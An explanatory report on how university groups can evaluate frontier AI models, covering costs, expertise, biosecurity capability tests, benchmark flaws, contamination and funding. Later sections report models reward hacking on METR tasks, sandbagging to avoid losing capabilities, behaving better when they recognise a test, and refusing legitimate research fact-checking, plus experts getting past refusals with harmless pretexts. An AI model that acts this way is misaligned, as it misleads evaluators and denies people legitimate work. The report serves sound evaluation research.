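*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) shows how much researchers can test on a small budget. The study tested six recent models on a guessing game. One copy of a model sees a set of Wikipedia paragraphs and asks yes-or-no questions to work out which one the experimenter has chosen. A second copy sees only the chosen paragraph and answers. The first copy gets just enough questions to identify the paragraph if each one halves the remaining candidates, from two questions for 4 paragraphs to ten for 1,024.

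Each model played 68 games on the same set of paragraphs. The 408 games cost $363, or 89 cents each, and the cost per model ranged from $16 to $121. The games needed no human grading because each final guess was either right or wrong.

Claude Opus 5 won 28 of its 68 games, and the other five models won between 45 and 56 each. The study had enough games to show that Opus 5 was worse than the rest, but not enough to rank the other five. At a win rate of 75%, 68 games per model can reliably detect a gap of about 21 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, but the best and worst of the five were 16 points apart. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and one such result among ten possible comparisons is weak evidence. Potash therefore separates Opus 5 from the rest but doesn't rank the other five.

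The study also shows how money can be wasted. In the largest games the model received the same 126,000 tokens of text eleven times. Anthropic's system cached about two million tokens per game and OpenAI's only 127,000 for the same games, which probably helps to explain why OpenAI's model was the most expensive to test. For one model, the software didn't recognise Google's signal that a reply had been cut short, so it treated fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves. This affected 33 of the model's 68 games, including the eight largest, all of which it lost. In a rerun with a lower reasoning setting, it won six of those eight. The $363 covers only the final games, so the project presumably cost more.

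### Are universities priced out?

Hugging Face claims that "many evaluators are already priced out", and that academic groups are now limited more by money than by technical skill. Its best evidence comes from the most demanding tests, such as PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. One pass costs about $9,500, so testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI created a cheaper version because many groups couldn't afford the full one. Even the Princeton project, which cost $40,000, mostly paid for a single attempt at each task. Eight attempts would have cost about $320,000.

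The article also promotes a scheme for sharing evaluation data, which would help more if costs were high. Its figures are still useful, but others suggest lower costs. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues took prices from a public leaderboard, where three frontier models each cost between $715 and $935 to run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or under $2 per task for real programming work. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 cost $122, a small fraction of the $2,829 run. Cheaper models reduce the cost further. For example, OpenAI charges a fifth as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra.

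Universities also don't always pay the full price themselves. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from two foundations and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI gave them credits for testing its models. Credits make the evaluator dependent on the company under test, and they may not cover its competitors' models. A group can run open-weight models on its university's own computers or rent the hardware. Hugging Face charges $2.50 an hour for an H100, a processor widely used for AI, so $10,000 buys 4,000 hours. One pass through METR's RE-Bench takes 56 to 336 of those hours, and the model itself costs extra.

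A typical research group can afford most kinds of evaluation. It can afford to compare models on questions or short agent tasks, find a safeguard that fails, or study one risk in depth with two models. For many of these studies, computing would cost less than a researcher's salary. But the group can't afford to test how well several frontier models do at their best on week-long tasks, with enough repeats to measure reliability.

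The gap between the cost of measuring a fixed level of performance and the cost of testing the best models may widen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) analysed prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because newer models could do the same work more cheaply. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A group that waits a year can therefore measure last year's level of performance at little cost, but a group that wants to keep testing the best models will probably need a growing budget.

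## The expertise an evaluation needs

An evaluation requires six skills: knowledge of the risk area, measurement design, statistics, software engineering for agents, elicitation, and secure handling of data. Most universities have people with the first three. The other three are concentrated in AI companies and a few specialist evaluators.

### What goes wrong when a skill is missing

A group that doesn't know the risk area will test whatever is easy to ask about, which in virology means textbook facts. But according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, much of the difficulty of laboratory work is in interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and deciding what to do next.

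Poor measurement design can weaken an evaluation even when it asks a good question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people who had a model's help with people who didn't. In one part of a virology test, the instructions for the human participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria. The researchers had to score people on the other seven, which made the comparison with the models less direct.

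A group without statistical expertise may mistake chance for an effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others, which makes the model look slightly harmful. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear difference. The researchers also assigned the model by clinician, and there were only 103 clinicians. Results from patients who shared a clinician were therefore not fully independent, just as answers to related test questions are not.

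Weak software engineering can make a technical fault look like a model's failure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI research skill, used an agent that sometimes stopped because the provider's service returned an error or the agent gave up, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to build software to restart it. In early trials, they also made a small change to another agent's harness that cut its model costs to about a fifth without affecting its results.

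Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR, for example, got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same Claude model. Refusals can have the same effect. In the virology test with the faulty instructions, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the models' average score.

Careless handling of data can ruin a test or help a criminal. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares each model's scores on the private and shared tasks, because a model that does much better on the shared ones may have seen them before. It puts canary strings (unique markers that make leaked text easy to find) in its tests and gives companies only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. It also withholds findings that could help someone cause harm.

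Universities have plenty of biologists, doctors, lawyers, psychologists and statisticians, though getting them to work on one project can be difficult. Agent engineering and elicitation skills are scarcer because people learn them by working with each new model, and companies and their chosen evaluators get new models first. Universities have some expertise in secure data handling. A medical school, for example, knows how to protect patient records but may never have had to keep test questions out of a model's training data.

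### The Virology Capabilities Test

Domain experts can write the tasks, grade the answers, question the model directly or serve as the comparison group. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) used them to write and check the questions and then to provide the human baseline.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they had almost six years on average. It found many of them by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where explaining the project was easier. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

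Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The questions cover methods that could be used in medicine or misused, but SecureBio excluded the most hazardous material.

For the baseline, virologists answered only questions in the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio reported that models had passed that point.

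Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship, against 21.6% for the experts. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be harder to pass using shortcuts. This suggests that shortcuts don't explain much of the model's lead.

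The experts may have scored low partly because the correct answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often disagree with that consensus. SecureBio thinks models are good at identifying the consensus because they have learned from so many experts' writing. The test also has only one exchange per question, as Cai (2025) points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, whereas a scientist with a failing experiment would ask follow-up questions.

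Experts also can't reliably write the answer key for a model that knows more than they do. SecureBio has already found questions on which models consistently disagree with the key. Its *When AI outgrows our best scientists* proposes tasks that are too hard for experts but whose answers people can still check, such as predicting the result of a new experiment.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, by Turner (2026), a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model being tested estimates how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. Twenty-one results are too few to measure small differences between models, but university laboratories produce unpublished results all the time, and almost nobody else can supply them.

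Experts also have to decide what counts as a good answer when a question has no single correct one. World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, has 96 open-ended questions, and graders check each answer against a list of points it must and must not include. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged whether a patient's treatment had failed.

### Experts who question the model

OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, mainly to test its claims about "novice uplift", meaning how much closer a model would bring a motivated beginner to doing the work competently. The experts recorded their judgements in surveys, which let OpenAI weigh them alongside its benchmark results.

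This kind of probing can reveal things a benchmark would miss. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real study not yet published. Only someone who knew about the study could have noticed the match. The scientists could also sometimes weaken the model's refusals by giving a harmless reason for a request.

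Probing a model costs little and needs no programming, so it suits a university group with the right specialists. But three people's impressions are hard to repeat, and experts may misjudge what a novice could do with the same model, because experts know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. The only way to find out how novices would do is to test some of them with the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

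In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

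Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used an AI model. The researchers blocked AI models on the control group's laptops and network, since secret use by that group would hide the model's effect.

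The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few participants succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results slightly favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

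OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most virologists on the VCT by then, so expert-level answers did not make novices competent virologists, partly because models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the hardest design task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The result applies only to the models of mid-2025, and much better ones are now available.

This kind of trial suits universities, but participants' time is expensive. If everyone attended every session, they would spend almost 24,000 hours in total. Paying them $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates in the novice study with the faulty instructions, would cost about $670,000.

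Recruitment is a large job too. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered. The researchers checked each one by hand and had 527 usable teams at the end.

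Many useful trials don't need a laboratory. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), a team that includes doctors and social scientists from Oxford, ran a randomised trial for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave members of the public medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a model or any other source they liked. A smaller group could use a similar design to study legal or financial advice.

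### Human baselines and their price

Collecting a human baseline can cost far more than testing the models. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from their results. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist attacks.

The evaluation separates this ability from programming skill by having the model under test only describe each experiment. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The tested model then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100 processor or five days have passed.

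Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limits and coding agent as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert who set the baseline needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

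An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The 24 expert runs cost about $219,000 in total, while the 42 runs by Opus 5.5, six on each of the seven tasks it didn't refuse, cost about $12,000. The model might have done better if it had been given as much money to spend as the experts.

A small or weak baseline group can change an evaluation's conclusion. If the experts had needed twice as much computing to reach the same scores, Opus 5.5's multiplier would have been about 4.6, even though the model would have been no better. TasteVal averages only three experts per task, so one brilliant or careless person can shift the result a lot. The published confidence interval accounts for differences between tasks and between runs, but apparently not for which experts signed up.

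Poor motivation has a similar effect, because people who give up early make the model look better. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this risk by paying each expert to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting and by using the best attempt rather than the average. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. When Hong and colleagues counted only the people who kept attending, the models' advantage in cell culture became statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

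The number of questions each person answers also matters. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on World Class Bio except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field. A group that can't afford a good baseline should still report how many people took part, how much each did and how it paid them. It can then claim that the model beat those people, but not that it beats experts in general.

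### How small teams fill the gaps

Shared software can replace some of the missing engineers. SecureBio, whose strength is biology, ran its agent tests of GPT-5.5 on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework. Inspect supplied a ready-made agent, and SecureBio added the biology tools, including a simulator for a laboratory robot. The choice of harness can still affect the score, so a group needs someone who understands the software.

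Existing tests save even more work. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs on each. Justen, the only author, could not have done this study alone if it had also required writing the questions and recruiting the experts.

Joint projects between universities and established evaluators are the best way to get skills that software can't provide. The evaluator can contribute engineers and run the university's test on unreleased models, while the university contributes specialists and participants. The laboratory trial worked partly in this way, since one of its senior authors also worked at METR. The partners should decide early who may see the questions and who may publish. The few experts in a subject may also have ties to the companies under test.

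AI models can now do much of the remaining work, such as writing code, reading transcripts and grading answers, but they introduce new errors. In TasteVal, an agent built on Opus 5.5 checked every run for reward hacking, and the researchers confirmed each case it reported. Their review could catch false reports but not cheating that the agent missed. The agent reported no cheating in Opus 5.5's own final results, which would be more convincing if a different model had done the checking. A group can measure such errors by having people label a random sample of runs, including ones that the AI checker passed.

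Models may also refuse to help with research on dangerous subjects. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a team of Claude agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests. The agents worked well at first, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he checked the review himself. A group that plans to rely on AI for such work should try it on a few real examples before setting the budget, and keep enough money to pay people if the model refuses.

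## Checking that the score measures what it claims to measure

Even with good access, enough tasks and the right experts, a group can produce a score that has little to do with the ability it wanted to measure. The evaluator first defines the ability, then checks the tasks and scoring, then the harness, and finally whether the model did something that distorted the result. This order matters because a broken task and a weak model can produce the same low score, so there is little point in studying the model's behaviour until the test works.

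### Defining the ability

Suppose the bilingual lawyers comparing a model's legal advice in Spanish and English translate 200 multiple-choice bar exam questions. Real clients often leave out the fact that decides their case, so a good adviser asks for it. The exam doesn't test that skill. The Spanish score could also be lower for reasons unrelated to law, such as a clumsy translation or a scoring program that looks for the English word "Answer". For good construct validity, the test has to cover the important parts of giving legal advice, and little else should affect the score.

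Many published benchmarks do not meet this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 of them. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

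| What the articles did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly every article had a weakness. Even among those that defined the ability they tested, 47.8% dealt with a contested idea such as harmlessness. This doesn't have to ruin a benchmark, as long as its creators explain which definition they chose.

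The percentages are approximate. When second reviewers coded 46 of the articles, their agreement with the first was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out anything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it covers few of today's agent tests.

Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include choosing representative tasks and measuring only the intended ability. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI companies often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers. A high score doesn't show that a model can calculate with less convenient numbers.

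Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as their main worked example. It was meant to test reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still get the multiplication wrong. They suggest letting the model submit a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then calculates. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more doubtful when people use it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

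Once a group has scores for several models, it can compare them with the same models' scores on other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The second condition is harder to meet because newer models usually do better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can be correlated even if the benchmarks measure different abilities.

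### Broken tasks and faulty scoring

Even a benchmark that clearly defines the ability it tests gives misleading scores if its software marks wrong answers as right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for testing agents. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the intended ability. It has outcome validity if the scoring program reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded.

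They checked ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the errors were large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent passes impossible tasks by doing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can change the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
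| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web tasks) | Lenient text matching and an AI grader that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks), browser section | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

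The error in τ-bench is easy to make. Some customers in the benchmark ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged booking. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the booking unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Such an agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Two simple trial runs would catch many such errors. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and a program that submits the reference solution should pass them all. Zhu and colleagues recommend the second run, and also checking a pilot for odd patterns, such as an agent that fails only the easy tasks. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack in trial runs, and the researchers found a shortcut in the set-up. They also found that the benchmark counted another attack as successful if a certain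 command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. That mistake had raised scores by about 33 points.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system, built at Berkeley, that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. It got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, and it identified 219 separate flaws. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The researchers also published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions to work through before releasing a benchmark.

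Careful human review can miss many faults in a benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 programming problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working solutions.

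The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the problems OpenAI did not re-examine may also include faulty ones. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faults in the benchmark could account for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of all the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Others have unstated requirements, which models may have guessed or remembered. Fixing a benchmark can therefore lower scores as well as raise them.

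AI models now make such audits affordable. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), followed by medicine (41.5%).

The agent makes mistakes too. When people checked 56 of the major faults it reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. That sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so its accuracy may differ on others. The agent also found only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of another benchmark had fixed independently. A group could use this free tool to decide which tasks to check first, but should not delete tasks only because it flags them.

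Reading the runs reveals faults that are hard to find in the task files. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring program had failed to detect it. In the rest, the task itself was broken, such as one that required the battery level of a virtual computer with no battery.

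Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their study cannot show how often agents pass when they should fail. If a group checks only the failures in its own test, its corrections will raise every score. The group should instead read a random sample of passes and failures from every model, have two people judge each run separately, and apply any correction to all the models.

### Harness and elicitation

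Once the tasks work, the next source of error is the harness. Evaluators need the strongest plausible harness to support a claim about a model's best performance, and the same harness for every model when they make a comparison.

OpenAI gives an example from its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task eventually exceeds that limit. A simple harness might drop the oldest steps, including facts the model still needs. With compaction, the harness instead keeps a shorter version of the important information. GPT-5.5 did better on the ranges with compaction.

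A group that tested GPT-5.5 without compaction and concluded that the model could not do these tasks would have measured a limit of the harness, which real users and attackers can avoid by choosing better software. When models are being compared, however, giving them all the same harness rules out harness engineering as an explanation for differences in their scores. If engineers spend a month improving one model's harness and an afternoon on another's, nobody can tell whether the model or the engineering made the difference.

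OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex software as a possible common harness, but Codex may well suit OpenAI's models best. If a group tests models with two or three harnesses and the ranking changes, it should report each ranking and not claim that one model is better overall.

Elicitation also includes prompts, tools, token budgets and the number of attempts. To avoid tuning these to the test itself, METR tries out harnesses and fixes technical failures on a small development set, then gets its result from a separate, larger set of tasks. This takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

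The number of attempts a model is given can change an evaluation's conclusion. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model solved 66.7% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt, and 90.5% at least once in five attempts. The first figure is more useful to a company that needs reliable software, and the second to anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An evaluator who ran only one attempt would probably have reported that the model couldn't do it.

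### Contamination

One sign of contamination is that a model can reproduce details of the tasks. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model output a problem's description and solution when given only its ID.

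A questioner who knows the solution can reveal it by accident, so OpenAI had another AI model check for this. A small group could also ask the model being tested about tasks written after its training ended. If it seems to "remember" those too, the questions are revealing the answers.

Success on a task that should be nearly impossible is another sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one, the tests required a feature that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning traces showed that it knew about the feature from the software's release notes. An outsider would not have seen those traces, but the pass alone is reason enough to investigate.

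These signs don't show how much contamination has raised the score. To estimate that, a group can write new tasks of the same kind and compare the results. Researchers did this with GSM8K, and models did considerably worse on the new questions. The new tasks may be harder, so the group should have people try both sets. If people do equally well on both and the model does much worse on the new set, the score on the new tasks is the better estimate of the model's ability.

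Agents can also find answers online during a test, as they did in the Princeton project. The group can prevent this by blocking internet access, or search the logs afterwards if the task requires the web.

### Refusals

Refusals are easy to see in a model's answers but harder to score. A refusal is a valid result if the group is studying how a product treats its users. When the group is measuring what the model can do, a refusal is closer to a missing answer, and the best correction is to repeat the task on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

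Without such a version, the group can report a range. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, and it would be 70% if the model could have done every task it refused. Leaving the refusals out gives 62.5%, which assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the others. That assumption is risky in biology or hacking, where a model may well refuse the most advanced requests.

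### Reward hacking

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can change a result. METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To work this out, METR first hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that time. One way to write such a curve is

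P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the examiners' formula for ability and difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day.

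GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

The record of a run can show signs of reward hacking, such as an attempt to read hidden tests or a solution that works only for the examples the tests use. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before it changes a score. It usually counts reward hacking as failure, which may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to solve the task properly.

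METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. Leaving those runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

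The estimate is unstable partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out. Scoring a few runs differently can therefore move the whole curve. A group in this position should publish every version of the estimate rather than choose one for the headline.

Repairing the tasks is a better long-term correction. When METR (2026) expanded its test suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because their instructions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack or their scoring had errors. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

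### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

An evaluator can test for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly and seeing whether its score falls. Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.5. In one condition, the model had reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. In the comparison condition, it had no such incentive.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of the tests. It answered everything correctly on two of them and got 99.6% right on a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that its predecessor GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

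The reasoning traces made the good result harder to interpret. On the third test, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in 0% of the comparison samples. In some samples, the model correctly described the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty, and either would produce the same scores.

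The 0% suggests that the incentive, rather than the questions, revealed to the model that it was being tested. An evaluator could make the incentive more realistic, check that signs of awareness have become rare in both conditions, and then compare the scores again.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning and measured how often the model then hid or misrepresented important information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted such passages, according to Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). If other models react the same way, tests they recognise will make them look better behaved than they are.

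Recent models are becoming harder to assess from their visible reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol showed fewer signs of evaluation awareness, but Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware or its awareness might only be less visible, Forkast reported. Examining a model's activations can help. In the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed awareness in only 0.8%.

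### What an outsider can check without reasoning traces

A university group can do most of these checks even without reasoning traces. Refusals appear in the answers, and anyone can ask a model what it remembers about a benchmark. If the group runs the harness, it also has a record of every command the agent ran and every file it changed. That record is often enough to identify a shortcut, though it doesn't show whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules.

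The central comparison in Apollo's sandbagging test requires only the model's answers. A group could ask a model the same 200 questions twice, once normally and once after it has read a document that gives it a reason to do badly. A clearly lower score the second time would be evidence of sandbagging, provided that the extra text didn't just distract the model. The group can check for distraction by using a document of the same length and style that contains no such reason. If the scores are the same in all three conditions, the model probably wasn't responding to that incentive, though it could still be underperforming in all of them.

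Evaluation awareness is the hardest distortion to check from outside. A group can present the same request as an exam question and as a message from an ordinary user, and see whether the model behaves differently. A difference would show that presentation matters. If there is no difference, the model may have treated both as tests, or it may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To distinguish these explanations, the group can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, and edit the reasoning as Apollo did with o3. The result may not carry over to closed models, but it would show whether the test scenario is easy to recognise.

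## Funding, contracts and the right to publish

A sound result is of little use if the evaluator isn't allowed to publish it or if readers suspect the evaluator went easy on the company. Both problems start before the test, when the evaluator and the company agree on funding, access and a contract.

### Money, tokens and continued access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credit for using its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor who hopes for work on the next model still has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI over the current one.

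METR takes no payment from AI companies. According to METR, its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that give it free model access. With more donations, METR could pay for its use of public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased models, for which it depends on the companies' goodwill.

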